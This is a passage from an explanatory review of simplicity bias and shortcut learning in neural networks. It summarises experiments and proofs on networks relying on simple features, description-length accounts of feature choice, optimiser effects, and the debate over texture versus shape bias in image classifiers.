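The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, even when there were 249 complex features to one simple one. They could learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one. The GoogLeNet network reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone, so the digits gave slightly higher accuracy on new pictures, as well as being simpler.

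Randomising the complex features left even the scores almost unchanged. In the two-weight model, the weak feature supplies a fifth of the score, so randomising it would change the score of every example whose new value came from the other class. These networks therefore relied on the simple feature more heavily than the two-weight model does, as one would expect if the weights compound across layers.

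*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* later reproduced the paired-picture result, with about 48% accuracy when the digits were randomised and 99.9% when the photographs were randomised. Adding a training penalty designed to favour simple functions did not change this, which is unsurprising because the shortcut is the simple feature.

Shah and colleagues also varied the optimiser, the activation function, the size of the initial weights and two methods for preventing overfitting, but none of these changes had any effect. They tested only four standard activation functions, so this result is compatible with the collage experiment by Teney and colleagues, who used a specially designed activation function to shift a network towards the photograph. Pretraining helped somewhat. A network that had first learned to use seven-band slabs kept some of its reliance on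 them after training on data with a linear feature, but it began to use the linear feature too.

### Why the slab loses

Shah and colleagues prove that a network will ignore a slab in a simplified version of their data. Each input has *d* numbers, the first of which equals the label *y*. The second is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, for positive ones. The rest are random noise. Separating the classes takes one cut on the first number and two on the second, which is the slab.

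The product of the label and the first number is always 1, so every example pushes the weights on that number in the same direction. The product of the label and the second number averages zero, because the positive examples at +1 and −1 cancel out. The second number can help a hidden unit only after the unit has begun to respond more to one side of the slab than the other, and small random weights create little of that difference. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises the proof as showing that the gradient towards the simpler boundary is consistently larger.

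The theorem applies to a network with one layer of *k* hidden units. Training changes the weights leading into those units and leaves their output weights fixed. The initial weights must be small, and there must be at least on the order of *d*² examples. The loss is the hinge loss, which is zero when an example's score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. After a limited number of steps, the weights on the first number are about 2/√*k* in size. The weights on the second are smaller by a factor of roughly √*d* and have barely moved from their random starting values.

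By then the network's scores have the correct sign and are close to 1 in magnitude, so the hinge loss is almost zero. The theorem doesn't cover longer training with the logistic loss, which never quite reaches zero. It holds even when the gap between the classes is much wider along the slab than along the linear feature, so it doesn't depend on the slab being fragile. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined simplicity bias more generally for networks of this depth and showed that they exhibit it.

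### A simple feature that is sometimes wrong

If networks relied on the simple feature only because all the features were perfectly predictive, making it slightly less accurate should lead them to use the complex ones instead. Shah and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the linear feature so that it could predict only 95% of the labels. Each of the other 49 features was a seven-band slab that could predict every label.

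They trained six networks, choosing the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%. Randomising all the slabs left it at about 94 to 95%, while randomising the noisy linear feature reduced it to 50%. The same networks could reach 100% when the training data did not contain the linear feature. The simplicity bias therefore lowered the networks' accuracy even on test data from the same distribution as the training data.

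Gradient starvation does not fully explain this result. After learning the linear feature, a network still gets some training examples wrong, and those errors could in principle lead it to learn the slabs. But training accuracy rose to between 98.4% and 99.9%, which suggests the networks mostly memorised those examples instead. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats the general problem as a trade-off between simplicity and predictive power.

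Combining several networks often improves accuracy because their mistakes differ. Shah and colleagues found that this helped when all the features were equally simple, since each network relied on different ones. Groups of five and ten networks improved test accuracy by about 15% and 20%. When the data included a noisy linear feature that could predict only 75% of the labels, groups of three, five and ten all stayed at 75% accuracy because every network had learned that feature and made the same mistakes.

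Adversarial training also failed to make networks use the complex features. This method alters each training example, within a fixed limit, to make it as hard as possible for the network, then trains the network on the altered version. On the paired pictures, it raised accuracy on altered images from almost zero to between 98% and 99%, but the networks still ignored the photographs. In a synthetic set, the researchers arranged the features so that a network could withstand changes larger than 0.30 only by using both the simple and the complex slabs. For changes up to 0.25, large networks succeeded using the simple slabs alone. Above 0.30, training failed and accuracy was no better than chance.

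### The XOR proof

In Shah and colleagues' theorem, half of the network is fixed. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network in which both layers are trained, using ordinary gradient descent on small batches and the logistic loss.

Each input is a string of *d* bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two bits differ and −1 if they match. This is the intended rule, called exclusive-or (XOR), and it is parity on two bits. The shortcut is the third bit, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining bits are noise. As in any parity task, the product of the label and either of the first two bits averages zero. The product of the label and the third bit averages 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 if λ is 10%.

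The proof divides training into three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the third bit comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that every unit supports the shortcut.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. If η is the step size and θ the size of the initial weights, a shortcut weight *w* grows at each step by about η(|*w*| + θ). An XOR weight grows by at most about η(|*w*| + θ/√*d*), leaving out logarithmic factors. Both compound at a similar rate, but the XOR weights have a much smaller head start.
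3. For most of training, the network already gets the ordinary examples right using the shortcut. Little error remains on them, and this now suppresses the growth of the XOR weights.

Starvation therefore begins only in the last phase, after the network has already come to rely on the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar continue the analysis to the point where the same network would have learned XOR if the third bit had been noise. As *d* grows, accuracy at that point approaches 100% on examples where the third bit agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it disagrees.

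The theorem requires fresh examples at every step, large enough batches, enough hidden units, and small initial weights and step sizes. Its most restrictive assumption is that λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d*, so that exceptions become vanishingly rare. Only the last phase needs this assumption. With a fixed share of exceptions, the network still learns the shortcut first, but the proof no longer shows that it keeps relying on it.

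Simulations suggest that a network may keep a shortcut even after it learns the intended feature. With 100 bits, ten hidden units and enough exceptions to the shortcut, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and some units began to learn XOR at around step 500. The network ended up with separate groups of units for XOR and the shortcut. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) also found in *Complexity Matters* that weights on a misleading feature can stay large after a network has confidently learned the intended one.

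Exceptions matter because a network that trusts the shortcut gets them confidently wrong, and confident mistakes produce large gradients. In a simplified model with one hidden unit, the shortcut's contribution to the score settles at γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), and the XOR weight then grows at the rate

*R* = 2λ(1 − λ)γ

This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. It approaches zero as exceptions disappear. The hundred cows and camels include no exceptions, so in a model like this one, nothing in training would move the network from using the grass to using the animal.

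### Absent or unused

Randomising a feature shows whether a network's output depends on it, but not whether the network has learned it. A network may contain information about a photograph in its inner layers without using that information to choose a label. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the feature from the activity of the inner layers. At least three situations are possible:

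| The feature is | Effect of randomising it | A probe of the inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| Not learned | None | Does no better than on an untrained network |
| Learned but unused | None | Does better than on an untrained network |
| Used but outvoted | Some scores change, labels usually do not | Does better than on an untrained network |

The two-weight model uses the weak feature, but the stronger one outweighs it. Shah and colleagues' tests rule this out for the photographs, since the scores stayed the same, but they cannot distinguish between the other two possibilities.

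Yunis returned to the paired pictures in 2026 with small four-layer networks. In the first round of training, the networks again relied on the digits alone. Swapping a 0 for a 1 made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the car for a truck changed nothing. Yunis then repeated the training. After each round, he used a standard decomposition to find the three most important directions in each weight matrix he was restricting, and barred later rounds from using them. In the first round, the top two directions in the first layer looked like detectors for the two digits. Without such directions, later networks began to use the photographs, and swapping the vehicle eventually made more than 70% of their answers wrong.

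He also trained a probe to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks. It scored 65.1% on networks from early rounds and 69.3% on networks from late rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks whose answers don't depend on the photograph may therefore still carry some information about it.

This is weak evidence that they learned it. Yunis gives no score for untrained networks and warns that the figures are probably too high, because the probe was almost as large as the network. The early rounds may also include networks that had already lost some of their directions. An untrained network passes on much of its input through its random weights. In a physics application, *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) found that probes on untrained networks did much better than a naive classifier. A probe might likewise detect the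 slab in the network from Shah and colleagues' theorem, since the network's weights on the slab stay close to their random starting values.

Even when a probe beats an untrained baseline, the network may not rely on the information the probe finds. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes signals that a probe can extract from signals that change the model's behaviour when researchers edit them. A probe can also fail even though the information is present. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that a network can store many features in overlapping directions, which can defeat a simple probe.

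The evidence that networks learn features they don't use is better for data that contain exceptions. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) studied networks that relied mainly on misleading features. The inner layers of these networks represented the intended features about as well as those of networks trained specifically to resist the misleading ones. Retraining only the last layer was enough to make the networks use the intended features.

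Theorists have proved that standard training can learn the intended feature or fail to, depending on the data. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes a two-layer network in which it fails. In the model in *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022), standard training is guaranteed to learn the intended feature well enough for a probe to use only if that feature is less noisy than the misleading one. The XOR simulations suggest one reason for the difference. When exceptions to the shortcut are common enough, a network can also learn the intended feature from its errors on them. The paired pictures contain no exceptions from which a network could learn to use the photograph.

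## How predictive power and the amount of data change the choice

In real data, the simple feature is usually wrong for some examples where the intended feature is right, such as the few cows that stand on sand. A network that always adopted the most accurate rule would then classify images by the animal, but networks often keep relying on the ground. How much they rely on it depends on how easily they can extract each feature and how many training examples they have.

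### Availability against predictive power

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictive power, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the raw input.

The researchers used artificial examples so that they could vary a feature's predictive power and its availability separately. Each example starts from two hidden numbers, one per feature, and a feature's predictive power is the probability that the sign of its number matches the label. This was 90% for the intended feature and between 50% and 90% for the shortcut. The researchers multiplied each number by an amplification factor, spread it over 100 inputs in a random direction, and added the two results. Amplification makes a feature more available but doesn't change its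 predictive power. They amplified the shortcut up to 64 times as much as the intended feature.

Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, because the two features make partly different mistakes and the best possible classifier may use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier. When the two features had equal predictive power, networks relied too much on the more available one. With enough amplification of the shortcut, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. One such network had a bias of 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models had almost none, but adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function produced the bias.

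The two-weight model in the previous section was also linear, yet it favoured the larger feature. Its two features were copies of each other, so every way of dividing the score between them fitted the data equally well. When features make different mistakes, one weighting is best, and a linear model trained for long enough will find it regardless of the size of the inputs.

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Hermann and colleagues derive a simple condition. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 if

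*a*₁μ₁ > *a*₂μ₂

where *a* is the amplification and μ is the distance of a class's average from the dividing line, which rises with predictive power. A predictive power of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, 85% to 1.04 and 75% to 0.67. By this formula, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time needs only 1.24 times the amplification of the intended feature to outweigh it, and one that is right 75% of the time needs 1.9 times. These figures are only illustrations, since the proof assumes an extremely wide network and tightly clustered data, and replaces the exact ReLU formula with an approximation.

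In pictures, a feature can become more available by covering more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet18, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network over-relied on it even if it was the less predictive of the two. In pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive power justified, so the researchers concluded that the background was more available. That reasoning is nearly circular, because it infers availability from the behaviour that availability is meant to explain. Their follow-up provides better evidence, because the network relied more on the bird when they enlarged it, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey.

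### When a longer rule pays for itself

Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 training examples in all their experiments with hidden numbers, but Marty and colleagues argue that the network's choice also depends on the amount of data. Their argument starts from the minimum description length principle, under which the best rule is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data.

Imagine that two people have the same photographs but only one of them has the labels. To pass the labels on, she can send a rule and then the corrections that her colleague needs wherever the rule is wrong or unsure. If the rule gives the true label a probability *p*, that label costs −log₂ *p* bits. With two equally common classes, a blind guess costs 1 bit, and a confident correct answer costs almost nothing. A rule that is right 90% of the time, and gives its answers exactly that much confidence,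 costs 0.47 bits per label on average. For *N* examples,

total cost = *L* + *N* × *c*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to state the rule and *c* is the average number of bits per label that it leaves unexplained. Simplicity lowers *L*, and predictive power lowers *c*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and leaves 0.3 bits per label to encode, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. A third rule also uses the setting. It might use the vegetation to identify the country where a photograph was taken, then adjust for how often cows stand on grass there. This rule takes 5,100 bits and leaves 0.06 per label.

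| Examples | Shortcut | Intended rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,200 | 5,160 |
| 5,000 | **1,600** | **1,600** | 5,400 |
| 20,000 | 6,100 | **3,100** | 6,300 |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | **11,100** | **11,100** |
| 500,000 | 150,100 | 51,100 | **35,100** |

The bold figures are the lowest in each row. Two rules tie when

*N* = (*L*₂ − *L*₁) / (*c*₁ − *c*₂)

which gives 1,000 / 0.2 = 5,000 for the shortcut and the intended rule, and 4,000 / 0.04 = 100,000 for the intended rule and the complex one. The intended rule wins only between those sizes. Below about 143 examples, even the shortcut isn't worth stating, and it is cheaper to send the labels one by one, which corresponds to memorising them.

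Collecting more data therefore helps up to a point and then hurts, because the complex rule will fail in a country that the training set doesn't cover. Marty and colleagues suggest that limited data can keep a network from learning such rules. The formula also applies to the hundred cows and camels, where the shortcut predicts as well as the intended rule. In that case *c*₁ equals *c*₂, so no amount of data offsets the longer rule's extra length.

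### Measuring length by speed of learning

To test this account, Marty and colleagues had to put a number on *L* for a neural network. They used prequential coding, a method that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to work by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. The sender never transmits a rule at all. Both sides start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure, and then:

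1. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's prediction, which is little better than a guess, so the label costs about 1 bit.
2. Both sides train their networks on that example and arrive at identical weights.
3. The sender encodes the next label using the updated prediction, and both sides train again.
4. They continue to the end, when the receiver has all the labels and a trained network too.

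The early labels cost more than they would have if the trained network had been there from the start. That excess is the estimate of the rule's length:

*L* ≈ Σᵢ (bits for label *i* at the time − bits for label *i* under the final network)

On a graph of loss per label against number of examples, *L* is the area between the curve and its final level. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network's loss is 1 bit per label until it learns a feature and 0.1 bits afterwards. Then *L* is 90 bits if the network learns the feature after 100 examples, and 1,800 bits if it needs 2,000.

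In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), the method compressed the MNIST labels to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original length, including whatever the network had to learn. Splitting this total into a part for the rule and a part for the labels is harder to justify. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the subtraction used to split it as useful but not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since proved that the excess is an upper bound on the description length of the network's parameters, if this length is measured relative to the parameters that training tends to produce.

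A length measured in this way depends on the learner as well as the rule. For example, a network already trained on other data may learn the same feature faster and so yield a shorter length. The account also risks being circular, because "networks prefer short rules" now comes close to "networks prefer what they learn quickly". It can still be tested, because Marty and colleagues measure each feature by itself and use the results to predict how many examples a network that sees all the features will need before it switches.

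### Coloured digits

They trained a small network with two hidden layers to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. Each picture could carry up to three features: the shape of the digit, its colour, and a watermark in the last column of pixels. They ran two versions of this task.

In one version, the shape always gave the right label, and the colour matched the label 75% of the time. Colour therefore left about 0.81 bits per label unexplained but was much quicker to learn. In the other version, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape matched the label only 85% of the time. Colour alone did not predict the label, because green meant "below 5" in half the pictures and "5 or above" in the other half. The watermark showed which half a picture belonged to, so colour and watermark together gave the label every time. To use them, a network had to memorise 100 arbitrary patterns,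 50 for each half.

To find the length of each feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other features in the pictures and trained networks on the result. Exact prequential coding would mean retraining after every picture, so they retrained on increasingly large sets of pictures and used each network to encode the next block. They then trained new networks on the unshuffled pictures and shuffled one feature at a time in the test pictures to see which feature the networks relied on.

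In the first version, the networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In the second version, they relied on shape with intermediate amounts of data and on the watermark with large amounts. The researchers repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermark patterns. The networks needed fewer examples to switch to shape when colour was less reliable, and more examples to switch to the watermark when it had more patterns. Across these settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which the correlation alone doesn't show, because it would be just as high if every prediction were wrong by the same factor.

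This is good evidence for the account in a narrow setting. The theory compares rules that each use a separate feature, so it predicts a sudden switch, but the real networks changed gradually and used both features for a while. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks have many partly predictive features that interact, and that a learner may blend them without any one dominating. They used only small networks and toy pictures because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

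The account may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a feature that was right 95% of the time when others were perfect. With such a feature, each label still takes about 0.29 bits to encode, so 10,000 labels take about 2,900 bits, compared with 10,000 bits for guessing. A perfect rule that takes 5,000 bits to state therefore shortens the total description if the alternative is guessing, but lengthens it if the alternative is the 95% feature. The same network could then learn the complex feature when it was alone and ignore it when the simple one was present. This is only a possible explanation, because Marty and colleagues did not measure the features in those experiments.

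### An optimiser that learns features more evenly

If a rule's length depends on the learner, changing the training algorithm could change which rule the network learns. The gradient for one layer is a table of numbers, which one can split into directions, each with its own size. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights furthest along the largest directions. Muon, an optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model, makes the sizes roughly equal before each step, so the weights move about equally far along all of them.

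This should help when the shortcut is the strong feature. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified version of Muon, used to train a linear model, learns all the main components of the data at the same rate, while gradient descent learns the dominant ones faster. Both methods reach the same solution in that model, so the advantage is temporary. They also trained a larger network on paired pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the vehicle always did. On the combinations that networks found hardest, Muon did better than ordinary gradient descent throughout training. Adam, an older and very common optimiser, eventually caught up with Muon, and did better than Muon on a language task.

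Learning features evenly can also do harm. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added a single bright pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position revealed the label, and tested the networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was relatively faint, gradient descent did better than Muon, because it learned the digit's shape first and relied on it for longer, while Muon learned the shape and the pixel at the same time. When the pixel was bright enough to become the dominant feature, Muon did better. The pattern was the same when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel and the test digits had a misleading one.

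The comparison uses each network's best score at any point in training, measured on pictures that isolate the intended feature. Someone who didn't know which feature was the shortcut could not identify that point. But the final networks also differed at the standard brightness, where the one trained by gradient descent relied more on the digit and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel, even though a probe could find both features in both networks.

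Dragutinović and colleagues also trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes. Gradient descent produced a network that could count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, and Muon did not. This result is fragile, because gradient descent lost its advantage when the researchers used a different loss or added standard transformer components that they had left out. The pixel experiment does establish that a simple cue can be weaker than a complicated one. A faint pixel is a very simple cue, yet gradient descent favoured the more complicated shape because it was the stronger signal.

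### When a better shortcut helps

In the description-length formula, a shortcut that is right more often leaves fewer bits per label to encode, so the intended rule should need more data to replace it. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a case where the reverse happens.

The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The intended feature was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was. They varied the share of the 16,384 training examples in which the two features agreed, and counted a run as successful if the network at some point got every example right in a test set where the two features always disagreed. Each figure below comes from 30 runs.

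| Share of training examples where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

At 50%, the largest number does not predict the label, so there is no shortcut to learn, yet the larger network never succeeded. At 90%, the larger network usually learned the shortcut and later stopped using it, while the smaller network kept using it.

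Chou and Hoang attribute this to what they call shortcut saturation, in which the network has learned the shortcut so well that the exceptions supply most of the gradient. With nine ordinary examples to each exception, the gradient from the exceptions was about 17 times as large as the gradient from the ordinary examples in the two-layer network, and 9 times as large in the one-layer network. They suggest that the extra layer lets the network learn the intended rule while keeping the shortcut.

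The XOR analysis in the previous section gives a similar result. By its formula, the intended feature does not grow when half of the examples are exceptions, and it grows fastest when about 18% are. That model describes a different task and network, but in both cases a moderately reliable shortcut makes the hard rule easier to learn than it is from data that contain only the hard rule. Marty and colleagues' method would miss this effect because it measures the length of each feature separately, without accounting for how learning one feature makes another easier to learn.

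A common remedy for shortcuts is to discard ordinary examples until only as many remain as there are exceptions. In this task, that would have produced the worst setting for the larger network. But Chou and Hoang did not test this remedy, and their evidence for the mechanism is correlational. Imbalance helped two-layer networks in all four of their main tasks, but a second layer did not always help, and in one task a one-layer network did best. In an easier version with smaller numbers, the larger network succeeded even with balanced data. Success was often temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs reached a perfect score at the 90% setting, but 15 of those later fell back to the shortcut.

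## Texture and shape in image recognition

Most of the experiments so far used artificial data, whose makers set how predictive and how available each feature was. Nobody sets these properties in ordinary photographs, so it is harder to tell which feature a network uses. The best-known attempt to find out examined the shape and texture of objects. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, and either may be enough to identify the animal.

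Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects mostly by texture. Many researchers had assumed that networks rely on shape, with early layers detecting edges and later layers combining them into wheels, windows and finally cars. Texture bias became a standard example of shortcut learning, but later experiments suggest that "texture" was partly the wrong word for what these networks use.

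### A cat with elephant skin

An obvious way to test whether a network relies on shape is to remove the texture. Geirhos and colleagues turned photographs into black silhouettes or line drawings, and networks recognised far fewer of them than people did. This doesn't establish that the networks rely on texture, because a network trained only on photographs might fail on such unfamiliar images whichever feature it uses in photographs.

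They therefore made cue conflicts, which are test images in which two features point to different answers:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.
2. They combined pairs of pictures by style transfer, a technique that uses a trained network to repaint one picture with the surface patterns of another. A cat repainted in this way keeps its outline but has an elephant's skin.
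3. They showed 1,280 of these images to networks and to people, and recorded whether each answer matched the shape, the texture or neither.

The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons, for categories such as bear, bottle and truck. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The score, known as shape bias, is

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

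where *n*ₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The human score agrees with older findings that people, including children learning new words, classify objects mainly by shape.

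### Training on repainted pictures

To find out whether the training data were responsible for the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues repainted each picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer predicts the label, but most of the shape survives. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary ImageNet.

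They also used BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only process small squares of a picture and add up the evidence from them. A BagNet can't use the spatial relationships between distant parts of an object. The table gives the share of test pictures for which the right label was among a network's top five predictions, when the network was trained and tested on the same kind of picture.

| Network | Ordinary pictures | Repainted pictures |
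|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, whole picture | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 70.0% | 10.0% |

ImageNet therefore has some of the same ambiguity as the cows and camels example. A rule that ignores how an object's parts are arranged gets most of the labels right, so training on those labels does little to make a network learn the arrangement. The ambiguity is only partial, because the unrestricted network still does better.

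Texture is also useful on ordinary photographs. The top prediction of the network trained only on repainted pictures was correct for 60.2% of ordinary ones, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds and then again on ordinary pictures raised accuracy to 76.7% and improved how well the network located objects in a scene. Networks trained on repainted pictures were more robust to nearly every kind of image distortion except blur, which Geirhos and colleagues attributed to their use of shape. That explanation is doubtful, since later research found that repainting can make networks more robust whether or not their shape bias increases.

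### Problems with the test images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict experiment on three grounds.

First, the supposed texture contains other features, because style transfer also copies colour and small pieces of outline. For manufactured objects, the textures included some shape information by design. The "texture" of a bottle was a picture of many bottles side by side, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised a small bottle.

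Style transfer also fills the whole image with the texture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. This makes the texture more available to the network than the shape. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments with circles and squares, covering more pixels was enough to make a network over-rely on a feature.

The last objection is that the human participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes when they were unsure.

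Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, checked whether people could recognise the shapes and textures. They measured agreement between participants with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes in the old images but only 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore have preferred shape partly because they could not identify the textures.

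The shape-bias score is itself flawed because it doesn't measure how much a network recognises overall. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores 8/(8 + 2) = 80%. One that identifies 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures gets the same score, although it recognises ten times as much. The score can also rise simply because a network gets worse at textures. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' weights with fewer and fewer bits, shape bias on the old images went up while accuracy on ordinary photographs went down. On the images Kim and colleagues made, the networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture.

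Measured shape bias also depends on which labels the network can choose from. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels, but the cue-conflict test considers only a few of them. With all the labels available, the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested identified 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures on average. With restricted labels, they identified 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with restricted labels, for the same networks and images. Both figures are below 50%, so the networks favored texture either way, though less strongly when the labels were restricted.

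Training on repainted pictures still had an effect despite these criticisms, because both versions of ResNet-50 were tested on the same images. However, the criticisms change how to interpret that effect. Repainting replaces colours and small contours along with texture, so the network may have learned to ignore all three.

Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, avoided several of these problems by starting from 3D computer models. They rendered 100 models from 12 angles on a black background and covered each with textures from other objects. The 125 participants pressed keys instead of clicking on icons, naming the shape in one block of trials and the texture in another. People were much better at naming the shapes than any of the networks, which included two transformers and a ResNet-50 trained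 partly on repainted pictures.

The networks' texture bias shrank when the images kept the shading that shows an object's depth. Silhouettes filled with a flat texture lack this shading, so tests that use them probably exaggerate the bias. The comparison with people is also slightly unfair, because the researchers told people which feature to name, while each network produced a single answer.

### Removing one feature at a time

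Burgert and colleagues replaced conflicts with suppression, which means weakening one feature and measuring how much accuracy a network keeps. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and four treatments:

- To disrupt global shape, the overall layout of an object, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, they used a 6 × 6 grid.
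- To reduce texture, they smoothed fine detail with a filter that preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the original pictures.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
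|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT, a transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from the smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy the same network kept after shuffling, so the architecture alone does not explain the reliance on local shape.

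There is good evidence that the network uses local shape. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, and shuffling squares barely changes such a region. A network that used only texture should therefore have lost little accuracy, but ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of it. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so the squares were about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. The coarse shuffle did little damage and the fine one did a lot, so many of the features the network needs probably fit inside the large squares but not the small ones. The seams between squares add false edges, which may account for some of the loss, though people saw the same seams and kept 76%.

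The evidence against a reliance on texture is weaker, partly because the treatments differed in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Comparing the resulting drops in performance therefore exaggerates the importance of shape.

Suppressing a cue also measures something different from putting two cues in conflict. The two-weight model described earlier classifies every example correctly when its strong feature is missing, but follows that feature whenever the two disagree. Similarly, a network could keep 80% of its accuracy when texture is reduced and still choose texture over shape when they conflict. The results show that ResNet-50 can often classify images correctly with less texture, but it may still prefer texture to shape.

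The same caution applies to the images that Kim and colleagues made to replace the old ones. They cover ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as brain coral. People agreed with each other much more than they had on the old images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The researchers score a network by how high it ranks the correct label among all its labels, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth.

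On these images, the standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old images. But the new images present each feature in as pure a form as possible, so the score compares how well a network can use each feature. It doesn't measure which feature the network follows when both are present and indicate different classes.

### Local shape without global shape

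People in the suppression experiment kept 97% of their accuracy when the researchers shuffled the nine large squares. Even people evidently do not need the object's overall layout to recognise these photographs, so a separate test is needed to show who can use that layout.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested networks on silhouettes, which have no surface texture. They took silhouettes that the networks classified correctly and altered them in two ways. In one version, they rearranged the parts of the object but preserved many of the local edges. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. In the other, they preserved the overall shape but changed the contour on a small scale. People had no difficulty with these images, but the networks could no longer classify them.

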